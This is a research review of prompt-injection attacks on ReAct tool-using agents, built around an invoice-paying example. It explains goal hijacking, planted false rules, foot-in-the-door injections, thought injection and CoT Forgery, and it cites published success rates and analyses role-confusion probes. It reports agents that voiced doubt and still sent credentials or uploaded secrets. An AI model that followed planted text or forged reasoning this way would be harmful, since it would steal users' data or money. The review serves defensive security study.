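# Reasoning-hijacking and confidence-manipulation attacks on ReAct-style tool-using agents

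## How a ReAct agent works and where untrusted text enters

A ReAct (reasoning and acting) agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly writing a thought, calling a tool and reading the result. A tool can be anything a program can operate, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a payment service. Much of what tools return comes from people other than the user, and some of them may want the agent to do things the user doesn't want.

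An attacker who can place text in a web page, an email or a shared file can therefore get the agent to read it. In the bluntest version, which researchers call goal hijacking, the attacker orders the agent to drop the user's task and do something else. Reasoning hijacking targets the steps between the task and the decision. For example, the attacker may plant a false rule that the agent applies while still doing the user's job. Confidence manipulation aims to change how sure the agent is of a conclusion, which matters when a system acts on confident conclusions and sends doubtful ones to a person.

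### The cycle

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) defines the design formally. At step $t$ the agent has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, the list of everything it has observed and done so far. It picks an action $a_t$ from a set $A$ according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. ReAct enlarges the set of actions to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. An action $\hat{a}_t$ from $L$ is called a thought. It has no effect outside the agent and returns no observation; it is only added to the context, so that $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$. The thoughts from one run, in order, make up the reasoning trace.

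The ReAct paper's main experiments used PaLM-540B, a large Google model, without extra training. The researchers wrote worked examples by hand for the prompt, six for HotpotQA (questions that need two or more Wikipedia passages) and three for Fever (claims to check against Wikipedia). The model could search for a page, look up a string in it, or finish with an answer. Compared with a version that acted without thoughts, including them slightly raised the share of exactly right answers on HotpotQA, from 25.7% to 27.4%, and accuracy on Fever, from 58.9% to 60.9%.

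Yao and colleagues read a sample of failed HotpotQA runs and found that none of the ReAct failures came from hallucination, which accounted for 56% of failures when the model reasoned without tools. But 23% of them came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering. No attacker was involved in these runs. The agent took its facts from the tools by design, so the quality of its reasoning depended on what they returned.

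Current models call tools through a built-in interface instead of the handwritten prompt, but the loop is the same. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model either asks for a tool call or writes a message to the user, which ends the run. For a tool call, the surrounding program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

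Who can see the thoughts has changed since 2022. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw reasoning of a Claude model. Developers get a summary or, by default on the newest models, an empty field. They also get an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which their program must send back unchanged with the tool result so that the server can decrypt it and put the original thoughts back into the prompt. Codex handles OpenAI's models in much the same way. The thoughts are therefore hidden from the developer and any attacker, but the model still reads them.

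A worked example in Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* shows that little else is different. A user asks how the revenue from 150 units at $50 compares with the monthly average. The model thinks, calls a calculator and reads 7,500. It thinks again, queries a database and reads 5,200, then thinks once more and answers. A current model may skip the thought when a request looks simple, but Yao and colleagues already let the model decide when to write one in tasks with many actions, such as text-based games.

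### One string of tokens, divided by labels

The instructions, the tool results and the agent's own thoughts reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In the raw format OpenAI publishes for its gpt-oss models, the system message comes first, followed by the developer's instructions with the list of tools, the user's question, the model's thought, its tool call and the tool's result. A special marker opens each message, a short header names its role, and another marker closes it. Earlier thoughts stay in the sequence during a series of tool calls because the model needs them to continue, but they drop out once it has given a final answer.

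When instructions conflict, the system role takes priority, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe how a model is supposed to treat text under each label. User text comes from outside, may be hostile and needs a response. Reasoning text is the model's own thinking, which it should trust and act on. Tool text is outside content that the model should use but never obey.

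A model learns these habits in training. The labels are tokens in the same string as the text they mark, and nothing in its design stops text under one label from influencing the model the way text under another is meant to. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) call this instruction-data ambiguity in *Reasoning Hijacking*. Ye and colleagues go further and argue that models judge where text came from mostly by how it sounds, which they call role confusion.

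The rule that an agent should use tool text but never obey it is also harder to follow than it looks. An agent that ignored everything in a tool result would be useless. The amount and due date on an invoice should affect what the agent does, but a sentence on the same invoice about how to verify the invoice is not clearly a fact or an order.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company runs an agent with tools to read a mailbox, look up a supplier's record, and make payments. The agent's standing instructions are to pay an invoice if the account number matches the supplier's record and the amount matches an approved order, and otherwise to ask the finance team. An employee tells the agent to handle a new invoice from Harrow Print, a supplier. Without an attacker, the agent goes through the cycle three times.

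| Pass | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The invoice should be in the mailbox, so read it first. | Open the latest email from Harrow Print | An invoice for €1,840 with an account number, a due date and a short note |
| 2 | Check the account and the amount before paying. | Look up Harrow Print's supplier record | The account number on file, an approved order for €1,840, contact details and remarks |
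| 3 | Both match, so the instructions allow payment. | Pay €1,840 to the account on file | Confirmation with a reference number |

The agent then tells the employee that it has paid, and the run ends.

Outsiders' text enters in the last column. In pass 1, whoever sent the email wrote nearly all of it: the subject line, the body, the attachment, and anything in the message's code that a mail program does not display. That sender may not have been Harrow Print. The supplier record in pass 2 belongs to the company, so the agent has good reason to trust it, but it also contains outsiders' text if a clerk once pasted a supplier's note into the remarks or if suppliers can edit their own contact details. The bank's confirmation in pass 3 is the hardest for an outsider to insert text into.

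Outsiders cannot write in the thought column, but from pass 2 onwards, the model has the email in its context when it writes each thought.

### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is text that gains more authority over a model than its source should have. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the user's message, as when an employee falsely tells an invoice agent that the finance director has approved a payment. In indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in content that the agent will read while working for somebody else, as when a stranger puts the same claim in an email. Indirect injection matters most for tool-using agents because the victim has done nothing unusual.

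Whether a sentence counts as an injection depends partly on what the user has asked the agent to do. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing a request to send a completed report to a certain address. That line is content to summarise if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has told the agent to carry out the document's instructions. A filter that looks for requests in incoming text would also flag every honest invoice, since each contains a request for money and an account to send it to.

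*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard early benchmark for tool-using agents. It pairs 17 user requests, each needing a different tool, with 62 attacker instructions, for a total of 1,054 test cases. Of the attacker instructions, 30 would harm the user directly, for example by transferring money or unlocking a door, and 32 would steal private data. The benchmark places these instructions only in fields that an outsider could plausibly fill, such as the text of a review of a doctor, but not the reviewer's name or the star rating.

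GPT-4 with a ReAct prompt that told it to avoid harmful tool calls followed the planted instruction in 23.6% of valid outputs (usually quoted as 24%). Adding a stock phrase telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions raised that to 47.0%. The same phrase lowered the rate for Claude-2 from 11.4% to 3.4%, so blunt wording could also make a model less likely to comply. A version of GPT-4 fine-tuned for tool calling followed the planted instruction in only 6.6% of valid outputs without the phrase. Data theft took two steps: the ReAct-prompted GPT-4 fetched the private data in 32.7% of valid cases, and once it had the data, it sent it to the attacker 97.7% of the time.

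These figures are now out of date. They also cover only a fixed part of the loop, because InjecAgent assumes that the first tool call succeeded, gives the agent a poisoned result and scores the next one or two actions. The planted text was always a direct instruction, so the benchmark tested goal hijacking but not false rules or forged thoughts.

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, ran the whole loop on a much smaller set of 20 scenarios and varied which tool result carried the planted order. GPT-4o-mini followed the order in 12 of 20 runs when it was in the first result, 4 of 20 when it was in the second and 2 of 20 when it was in the third. Much of that drop occurred because the agent finished before reading the planted text in 13 of the 20 runs for the second position, and in 13 of 20 for the third. When the agent did read the text,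 it followed the order in 12 of 18 runs for the first position, 4 of 7 for the second and 2 of 7 for the third. This may still be a decline, but there is far too little data to be sure. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the planted orders at any position, partly because it resisted them and partly because it often called few tools or none, which also keeps an agent away from poisoned results. The invoice agent's first result is the email, so the outsider has the best position in the run.

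### What an attacker can aim at

On each pass through the loop, the agent chooses a tool and its inputs. Chang and colleagues distinguish injections that add, remove or reorder actions from those that change only the inputs. If the employee asked only for a summary of an invoice and the agent pays it, the planted text has added an action. If the employee asked for payment and the money goes to the wrong account, the planted text has changed an input. A check on tool names would miss this second attack because the agent calls only the tools the employee expected. Some attacks influence the tool call through the thought that precedes it. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tuned planted text until the agent's next thought was likely to begin by announcing the attacker's tool. This required full access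 to a small open model.

The agent, or the system around it, must also decide whether a conclusion is certain enough to act on. In one variant from the original ReAct work, the model sampled several answers from its own knowledge and turned to the tools if fewer than half agreed. A payment system might use a confidence gate, which lets a payment through without review when a confidence score reaches a threshold. A fraudster wants to raise the invoice agent's confidence that a changed account number is genuine, while someone trying to delay a rival's payments wants to lower the agent's confidence in them.

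The model also decides when to stop. In the 2022 design it ends a run by choosing the finish action, and in Codex by writing to the user instead of calling another tool. Developers can cap the number of steps (Yao and colleagues allowed seven on HotpotQA and five on Fever), but below the cap the model judges whether the work is complete. If the email convinces the invoice agent that someone has already checked the account, the agent may skip pass 2 and pay. If the email keeps raising new things to verify, the agent may never pay the supplier.

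### The senses of "reasoning hijacking"

The phrase "reasoning hijacking" has no settled meaning yet. Liu and colleagues use it for attacks that plant false decision rules, and they set three conditions: the task instruction is unchanged, no planted text directly commands an answer or a new task, and the model's final label differs from the one it would otherwise have given. Their example is an email filter that reads a made-up rule that only messages with active links count as spam, and so lets through a spam message that has none. Their experiments are single-turn classification of emails, comments and reviews, with no tools. The third condition also excludes failed attempts, which is odd in a definition.

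Other researchers mean text that imitates or steers the model's own thoughts. Ye and colleagues call their version CoT Forgery, after "chain of thought", and test it in chat and in an agent with a command line. *UDora* (2025), whose subtitle refers to hijacking agents' "own reasoning", records an agent's reasoning, inserts the name of the attacker's tool at chosen points, and uses the result to guide the search for an attack string. This approach overlaps considerably with the use of false rules, since the planted text in Liu and colleagues' attack ends with a forged check of the message against the false rules.

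Two other papers use the term "reasoning hijacking" for attacks outside the subject of this report. *Strong but Brittle* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses "Reasoning Hijack" for a jailbreak in which the user of a chat model replaces the model's reasoning with attacker-written reasoning, so that it answers requests it would normally refuse. *Stop Fixating on Prompts* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "Reasoning Hijacking" for one stage of an attack that requires access to the agent's memory store. In that stage, a small trained scorer re-ranks the agent's candidate answers.

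From here on, reasoning hijacking means an injection meant to change how a tool-using agent reasons towards a decision, through a false rule or a forged thought, whether or not it succeeds.

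## Why a planted thought tends to become an action

A planted request reaches the invoice agent's tools through its thoughts when the agent lists the request in a thought as something to do and then does it. Experiments on older models suggest that an agent that lists the request nearly always acts on it. It is much less clear whether thoughts control actions in general, and at least one newer model did not take up planted requests in the first place.

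### A harmless request before the malicious one

*Breaking ReAct Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024) studies an attack that puts a small harmless request, such as an arithmetic problem, before the malicious request in an ordinary injection. The paper calls this the foot-in-the-door attack, after a 1966 psychology finding that people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

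In one example, a user asks an agent to fix a bug on a WordPress site. The agent reads a GitHub issue about the bug, where an attacker has written two requests, one to add two numbers and one to send the administrator's credentials to the attacker. In its next thought, the agent adopts both requests as tasks. It calls the calculator, reads the answer, and then sends the credentials.

The researchers measured the effect on the 510 InjecAgent cases in which a single harmful action completes the attack. Unlike in the original benchmark, the agent's loop kept running, and GPT-4o-mini generated a realistic result for each further tool call. An attack succeeded if the agent called the attacker's tool with the attacker's inputs. The four models tested were Mixtral-8x7B, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini, which date from 2023 or 2024 and are much less capable than current models.

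Averaged over the four models, the plain injection succeeded in 41.9% of valid runs, and putting the calculator request in front raised this to 81.8%. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose the most, from 9.3% to 65.5%. Other harmless requests, such as converting a currency or setting a timer, worked nearly as well, and the average over all eight requests tested was 76.4%. On InjecAgent's 544 data-theft cases, the mean rose from 54.9% to 80.2%, although Mixtral's rate rose only from 49.0% to 54.8%.

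Another test used harmless requests for tools that the agent did not have. The calculator version still beat the plain attack, at 56.9%, but its average was the highest of the eight. The mean over all eight was 47.0%, and both Llama models carried out the attack slightly less often than with no harmless request.

The name "foot-in-the-door", borrowed from psychology, fits the results rather badly. Nakash and colleagues separately varied where the sum appeared in the text and which action the agent was told to do first. When the sum appeared first but the agent was told to do the harmful action first, GPT-4o-mini still carried out the attack in 52.1% of valid runs, before it had done the sum. Placement in the text mattered more than the order of the actions, since the rate fell to 25.4% when the sum appeared after the malicious request, even though the agent was still told to do the sum first.

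Perhaps a harmless opening just makes the whole passage look like routine work, so the agent copies all of it into its thought. For the invoice agent, an equivalent email would ask it to add up the line items and then pay a second account.

### Runs that the percentages leave out

Like the InjecAgent researchers, Nakash and colleagues calculated attack success rates from valid outputs only. An output is invalid if it breaks the required format, calls a tool that does not exist, or has no meaningful content. The success rate over all runs is the rate among valid runs multiplied by the share of runs that were valid.

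This makes a large difference for Llama-3.1-70B. Under the plain attack, only 51.2% of its outputs were valid, so the reported 70.5% comes to about 36% of all runs (0.705 × 0.512). With a harmless request for a tool the agent had, 88.8% of outputs were valid, so the eight-tool average of 91.6% comes to about 81% of all runs.

| Model | Plain attack, valid runs | Plain attack, all runs | Harmless request first, valid runs | Harmless request first, all runs |
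|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.3% | 8% | 54.1% | 52% |
| Llama-3-70B | 57.5% | 40% | 93.8% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.5% | 36% | 91.6% | 81% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 30.3% | 24% | 66.2% | 54% |
| Mean | 41.9% | 27% | 76.4% | 69% |

The harmless request adds about 42 points on average over all runs, compared with 34.5 over valid runs. Nakash and colleagues write that validity stayed stable across the attacks, but their appendix lists mean validity as 71.8% for the plain attack and 90.1% with the harmless request. A run that begins with an easy calculator call may be less likely to break down.

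The multiplication counts every invalid output as a failed attack. A real system might instead ask the model to try again, and some of the retried attacks would succeed. If all of them did, the success rate on Llama-3.1-70B would be 85% for the plain attack and 93% for the version with the harmless request. The possible ranges for that model, 36–85% and 81–93%, therefore overlap, but the ranges for the other three models don't. The result is clearest for GPT-4o-mini, at 8–20% for the plain attack and 52–56% with the harmless request.

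### When the researchers wrote the thought

To test whether the thought causes the action, Nakash and colleagues wrote the thought themselves. After the agent had read the poisoned tool result, they filled in its next thought with one sentence stating that it needed to carry out the attacker's request, and let the model continue from there. They call this thought injection. An outside attacker, who can write only in tool results, can't do it. (Forged reasoning, which imitates a thought from inside a tool result, is a separate attack.)

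The inserted thought raised the plain attack's mean success from 41.9% to 87.8% of valid runs. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 9.3% to 95.4%. When the tool result also contained the harmless request and the thought mentioned both requests, mean success was 97.1%, and every model was above 95%. When the thought mentioned only the harmless request and left the malicious one to the tool result, success was still 93.0%, compared with 81.8% when the model wrote its own thought.

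Nakash and colleagues conclude that a ReAct agent judges safety mostly while writing its thought and seldom reconsiders afterwards. The GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral results support this strongly, but the Llama results support it less well. On Llama-3.1-70B, inserting the malicious thought raised the plain attack's success rate only from 70.5% to 77.6%, while the harmless request with no inserted thought reached 96.0%. If the agent's thought were the only check on whether it acts on a request, inserting the malicious thought should have worked at least as well as the harmless request. Invalid runs may explain part of the gap, but the researchers report no validity rates for thought injection, so this can't be checked.

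The result for harmless thoughts also did not carry over to data theft, where inserting one lowered the mean from 80.2% to 76.2%. The inserted sentence repeated the attacker's request as well as putting it in the agent's voice, so some of the effect could come from the repetition. The researchers did not control for this by placing the same sentence elsewhere, such as at the end of the tool result.

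Some agents expressed doubt in a thought and then carried out the harmful action anyway. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent looking up a laptop notices that the product description contains a sum and a request to change a security policy. It remarks that these seem unrelated to the product, then decides to deal with them separately. Nakash and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models tend to continue from thought to action because they are trained on transcripts in which an action always follows a thought.

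The foot-in-the-door study doesn't report how often agents expressed doubt before carrying out the attacker's request, but one of its defences gives a rough idea. A reflector that stopped the run after any hesitant thought prevented 5% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on GPT-4o-mini and 32% of those on Llama-3-70B. Most successful attacks therefore seem to have involved no visible hesitation by the agent.

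### The case that thoughts barely matter

Other work from the same period appears to support the opposite conclusion. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) argued that the gains from ReAct depend very little on the content of the thoughts. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) repeated the tests on more models.

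The critics mainly tested AlfWorld, a text game in which the agent moves around a house, finding objects and putting them somewhere. Yao and colleagues had used it in the original ReAct work, with two solved examples in the prompt. The critics rewrote the thoughts in those examples and kept everything else. In the placebo version, they replaced each thought with a stock phrase of encouragement that had no information about the task. In another version, they removed the thoughts.

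| Model | Tasks solved with no thoughts | With ReAct thoughts | With placebo thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3% | 27.6% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44% | 50.7% | 41% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70.0% | 26.7% | 36.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 56.6% | 30% |

Two of the three GPT models did at least as well with empty thoughts as with useful ones, and GPT-4 did far better with none. How closely the examples resembled the task mattered much more. When both examples showed a different kind of household chore, no model solved more than 7% of tasks. The critics conclude that the models were mostly copying patterns from the examples.

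Claude 3 Opus is an exception. It did best of the four models with ReAct thoughts, completing about 34 of 60 tasks, but the placebo cut that to 18. Bhambri and colleagues also ran the tests on a simulated shopping site, but success there never exceeded 8% in any condition, which is too low to tell the versions apart.

The findings on AlfWorld and on thought injection can both hold because the experiments changed different things and measured different outcomes. Bhambri and colleagues changed the thoughts in the worked examples and let the model write its own during the task, whereas Nakash and colleagues replaced a thought in the middle of a live run. Finishing a household chore takes a string of correct actions in a house that the agent has to explore, while the attack needs only one action, which the thought has already named. A thought about looking in the first cabinet can send the agent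 there even if the soap is somewhere else, in which case the action doesn't help finish the task.

One of the critics' results does count against Nakash and colleagues' findings. In AlfWorld, the action that followed a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5-Instruct and about 80% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so an agent can write a thought and fail to turn it into a workable action. The two teams define invalid actions somewhat differently, but the attack figures would largely exclude such failures because they cover only valid outputs. The link from thought to action is probably strongest when the thought calls for one simple use of a tool that the prompt describes.

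I would expect both findings to hold, since nothing in either contradicts the other.

Neither team tested whether an agent that has read the malicious request still takes the harmful action when its thought is replaced with an irrelevant one. This experiment would settle how much the thought contributes to an attack. If the agent still took that action, the planted text would be affecting the tool call directly rather than through the thought.

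### Evidence from 2026 models

Several 2026 experiments tested the link between reasoning and action in newer models, but none involved an attacker or repeated the foot-in-the-door attack. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, placed gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, in a grid drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose one of four directions. When they pasted in the start of its reasoning from a different decision, the forced choice followed the pasted text. Editing the model's internal activations gave them much less control. This experiment is the closest recent parallel to thought injection, and it also suggests that planted reasoning tends to steer the action.

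Okcu and colleagues also found that the model's preferred direction typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions the reasoning also stated a choice, and the preference had nearly always settled before that, by a median of 523 tokens. An attack that influences the early part of a thought may therefore have succeeded long before the thought states any intention. In three failures they describe, the model chose a direction even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that a wall blocked that direction. These cases resemble the hesitant thoughts in the older attack runs.

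The effect also depends on which part of the reasoning changes. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), researchers edited a single stated fact in the finished reasoning of two small Qwen models that were managing files. The edit almost never changed whether the agent moved the file in question. In one case, the edited reasoning listed a log file as unlocked, but its conclusion still named another file as the only unlocked one, and the agent acted on the conclusion. When the file was locked, the edit shifted the log probability of the move command by only about a quarter as much as replacing the whole reasoning did. But the researchers made the edit after the model had written its plan, so the result does not apply to false facts that an agent reads beforehand.

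*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that hints inserted into the thinking of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models influenced their answers. The experiments used single-turn questions and no tools.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) provides the main evidence on the other side. It trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations and could detect a decision to call a tool before the visible reasoning began. The paper suggests that the reasoning may sometimes justify a choice the model has already made. This is compatible with the pasted-reasoning results, because a model can start with a leaning and still follow supplied reasoning that differs from it. But if the decision also comes first with planted requests, some attacks determine the model's choice while it reads the tool result, and the thought only records that choice.

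### Which planted requests the agent takes up

The agent first has to accept the request, and whether it does seems to depend partly on when it reads it. In Rashidi's test of where the planted text appears, text in the first tool result accounted for 67% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini. Rashidi suggests that an agent with no results yet has little to weigh against the planted instruction, while later it has a task well under way, but acknowledges that runs that reach a third tool may simply involve different kinds of task.

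Rashidi recommends cleaning at least the first tool result, because this would have caught two thirds of the successful attacks. That share depends on the experiment's design, which gave each position 20 runs. A real attacker who knew about the filter would aim for the second result, where three of the four file-theft scenarios succeeded. No attack succeeded at the fourth or fifth position, but every task needed only three tools, so the agent rarely got that far. A software bug also kept the planted text from reaching the agent in five combinations of scenario and position. Given how the bug worked, these must have been later positions, so the success figures for later positions may be too low.

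Wording probably matters too, despite Rashidi's finding of no significant effect. When the planted text was in the first result, GPT-4o-mini followed it in 15 of 20 runs if the text assigned the agent a new role, 12 if it posed as an urgent system notice, 11 if it presented the extra step as helpful to the user, and 5 if it was a plain note. Rashidi compared each version only with the system notice, and the plain note came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.054). Comparing the new role with the plain note using the same test gives a p-value of about 0.004, or about 0.02 after correcting for the six possible pairs. However, each style had only one template, so the difference may not hold for other phrasings.

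Capping the number of turns made little difference. GPT-4o-mini followed text in the first result in 60% of runs with a cap of three or five turns and 65% with a cap of seven. Most runs ended within three tool calls anyway.

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the newer of Rashidi's two models, the attack's success rate of zero rests on few runs in which the model read the planted text. With the text in the first position, Haiku called no tool in 9 of 20 runs. In the other 11 it called at least one tool and did not comply, which is encouraging but compatible with a true success rate of more than 20%. Rashidi inferred resistance from the number of tool calls, so the result does not show whether the model recognised an attack or just ignored an irrelevant sentence. Rashidi also tested Haiku only with the urgent system notice, a very conspicuous injection, and not with attacks that begin with a harmless request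 or imitate the model's own reasoning.

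## Forged reasoning that the agent takes for its own

Nakash and colleagues got their highest success rates by writing the agent's thought themselves, which an outside attacker can't do. Ye and colleagues introduced CoT Forgery, an attack meant to get the same effect from inside a tool result. The attacker writes a paragraph that reads like the model's own reasoning and concludes that some harmful action is allowed, then leaves it in a page or file that the agent will read. If the model mistakes the paragraph for its own earlier reasoning, it may act on the conclusion without questioning it.

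### CoT Forgery in a tool loop

The planted text combines an order, written as if from a user, with a paragraph of forged reasoning that justifies it. A helper model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes the paragraph after seeing the order and a few samples of the target model's real reasoning. Some targets hide their reasoning, so the researchers used prompts that made parts of it appear in the visible answer. One set of samples worked for most targets because several model families reason in similar prose. The attacker gets one attempt and does not revise the text after seeing how the model responds.

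Ye and colleagues tested this on a ReAct agent with a command line and a workspace containing a file of secrets. The user asked for a summary of a web page and warned the agent not to carry out malicious commands in the page's code. The researchers made two versions of each of 100 Wikipedia pages, one with a hidden order to upload the secrets and one with the same kind of order followed by forged reasoning.

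The order alone succeeded on 0–2% of pages, except with gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded on 26%. Adding the forged reasoning raised success to 56–70% on every model tested. A judge model read each transcript and counted any attempt to upload the file as a success, even if the upload failed.

In the only published transcript, the agent notes that it shouldn't upload secrets but still follows the forged paragraph. An attacker targeting the invoice agent might add a paragraph below the invoice, written as if the agent had already decided that company policy covers a supplier's change of bank.

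### Style counts for more than the argument

Ye and colleagues moved to single-turn chat without tools to find out why the forgery works. They added forged reasoning to user messages containing requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests. The forgery raised the six OpenAI models' compliance from 0–4% of requests to more than 80% on o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and to 17–52% on the three GPT-5 models.

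The researchers then replaced the justifications with absurd ones, such as the user wearing a green shirt or owning a lucky coin. These succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible justifications. A model weighing the argument should have rejected most of the absurd ones.

In another version, the helper model rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but dropping the phrasing typical of the target's reasoning. Average success fell from 61% to 10%, with a drop on every model. Ye and colleagues also changed the style one feature at a time on gpt-oss-20b. The middle column below measures how strongly the model's internal state marks the text as its own reasoning, as explained in the next part.

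| Change to the forged text | Registers as own reasoning | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| "We" and "us" replaced | 75% | 58% |
| The phrase "The user" replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Five most typical phrases replaced | 60% | 42% |
| Clipped sentences turned into full ones | 42% | 26% |
| All style removed | 20% | 10% |

Replacing one two-word phrase lowered the attack's success rate by 19 points. The percentages in this table are doubtful, though, because it gives gpt-oss-20b a starting rate of 61%, which is the average for all six models, while the main chat experiment has that model above 80%. The order of the rows is probably more reliable.

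### Role probes

Ye and colleagues attribute these results to role confusion, the model's tendency to infer who wrote a passage from how it sounds. To test this, they needed to measure which role a model assigns to text. Training a classifier on ordinary conversations wouldn't work, because text labelled as reasoning nearly always sounds like reasoning, so the classifier could learn to detect either the style or the role.

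So they took 250 passages of ordinary web text per model and wrapped each one in five different labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Only the label differed between the copies. They ran the copies through the model, recorded the hidden state $h_t$ (the vector of internal activations) at each token $t$, and trained a linear classifier to tell from $h_t$ which label surrounded the token. The classifier is a multinomial logistic regression, so for each role $r$ it gives

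$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h_t + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot h_t + b_{r'})}$$

where $w_r$ and $b_r$ are the weights it has learned for that role. The researchers call this classifier a role probe. They define the CoTness of a token as $\text{CoTness}(t) = P(\text{CoT} \mid h_t)$, and define Userness, Toolness and the rest in the same way.

They tried the probe on a conversation between a user and gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and the user's messages 3%. The reasoning still scored 83% when they removed every label, and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as user text. The probe had learned to detect only the effect of a label on the hidden state, so the reasoning style must produce much the same internal pattern as the label.

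In the chat attacks on gpt-oss-20b, forged reasoning averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. Ye and colleagues suggest that forgeries scored higher because they contain more of the phrasing typical of reasoning. With the style removed, the same forgeries averaged 29%. In 100 attacks through tool results, the forged reasoning averaged 84% CoTness, and the accompanying order averaged 51% Userness and only 33% Toolness.

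Position, as well as style, can confuse the model about roles. In gpt-oss-20b, text near the start of the context registers as system text whether or not it has a system label, while a correctly labelled system message placed 100 tokens in scored only about 5% Systemness. Role confusion can also occur without an attacker. Ye and colleagues cite reports of Claude writing something that sounds like a user's command, then treating it as the user's instruction on a later turn. An agent that asks permission before it acts could approve its own request this way.

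### Whether role confusion causes the attacks

Ye and colleagues sorted 626 chat attempts on gpt-oss-20b by the CoTness of the forged text. The success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attempts consisted of 313 forgeries and the same 313 with the style removed. The success rate would rise steeply with any measure that separates those two sets, even one that doesn't predict success within either set.

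One of the paper's authors, posting on the forum LessWrong as charlescye, concedes much of this. CoTness does not usefully predict success among forgeries written in the same style, and removing the style changes many things at once, so another of those changes could explain the drop in attack success. The partial edits in the table above slightly strengthen the case for CoTness, since attack success never rose as CoTness fell.

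The evidence is better for ordinary injections, where a hidden order imitates the user. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 templates around one fixed order to upload a secrets file. Some templates explicitly attributed the order to the user, some to a tool, and others copied the chat formats of different models. The researchers measured Userness only on the words of the order, which were the same in every template. In 1,000 runs of a gpt-oss-20b agent, the attack's success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Userness still predicted success after they controlled for the role that the template claimed. In their regression, a ten-point increase in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

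The argument that Userness causes compliance works by elimination. Userness is measured before the model complies, so compliance can't be causing it. A hidden common cause would have to change with the real labels, respond to plain-text claims about who is speaking, and make the model more likely to obey. charlescye thinks that anything meeting all three conditions is role perception or a part of it. This is fairly persuasive, but the common cause might instead be a general sense that a passage is an instruction to carry out, whoever wrote it. User labels and the words "the user says" would both strengthen that sense. Whether this counts as confusion about the speaker is partly a matter of definition, but the two explanations would call for different fixes.

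Researchers usually settle such a question by changing the internal state directly and checking whether the behaviour changes too. charlescye reports that the team's attempts at this looked good at first but did not hold up, and now describes the probe directions as downstream measurements of role perception, not its cause. An independent replication on LessWrong, *role confusion sounding like the cause is indistinguishable*, reproduced the direction of the main results on a single consumer graphics card, but not their size. It also tried two kinds of internal edit, and neither settled the causal claim. Another LessWrong post, *steering role confusion*, raises the same concern that the probes may not measure the changes that make a model perceive a role.

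Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, give the most detailed account of why a probe can read a distinction at a layer where editing it doesn't change what the model does. They studied small open models and a simpler distinction, whether a command in the prompt is an instruction to follow or data to process. In Qwen-2.5-7B they found the direction in the hidden state that separates the two, then swapped only the component along that direction between pairs of prompts asking for different tools. At layers 8 to 16 the swap never changed the model's choice of tool, even though a probe could already tell instructions from data. At layers 18 to 22 it changed 82–98% of 100 choices.

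The prompts in each pair differed in the requested tool, not in role, so the swap doesn't isolate the effect of role. But in a controlled test, a separate edit along the role direction at layer 24 cut attack success from 46% to 26% without hurting ordinary tasks. Some of what the probes measure therefore seems to affect behaviour, at least for instructions and data, though Yu and colleagues didn't test forged reasoning.

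### What carries over to larger models

Ye and colleagues ran their probes on four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. On all four, user-style text kept a Userness of 76–88% when they relabelled it as tool output, but this comparison covered only user-style and assistant-style text. The CoTness figures come from gpt-oss-20b wherever the paper names a model. The researchers later wrote that this model separates the roles unusually cleanly and that many models don't separate the reasoning role well. So the evidence from models' internals that they mistake forged reasoning for their own rests mainly on one fairly small model.

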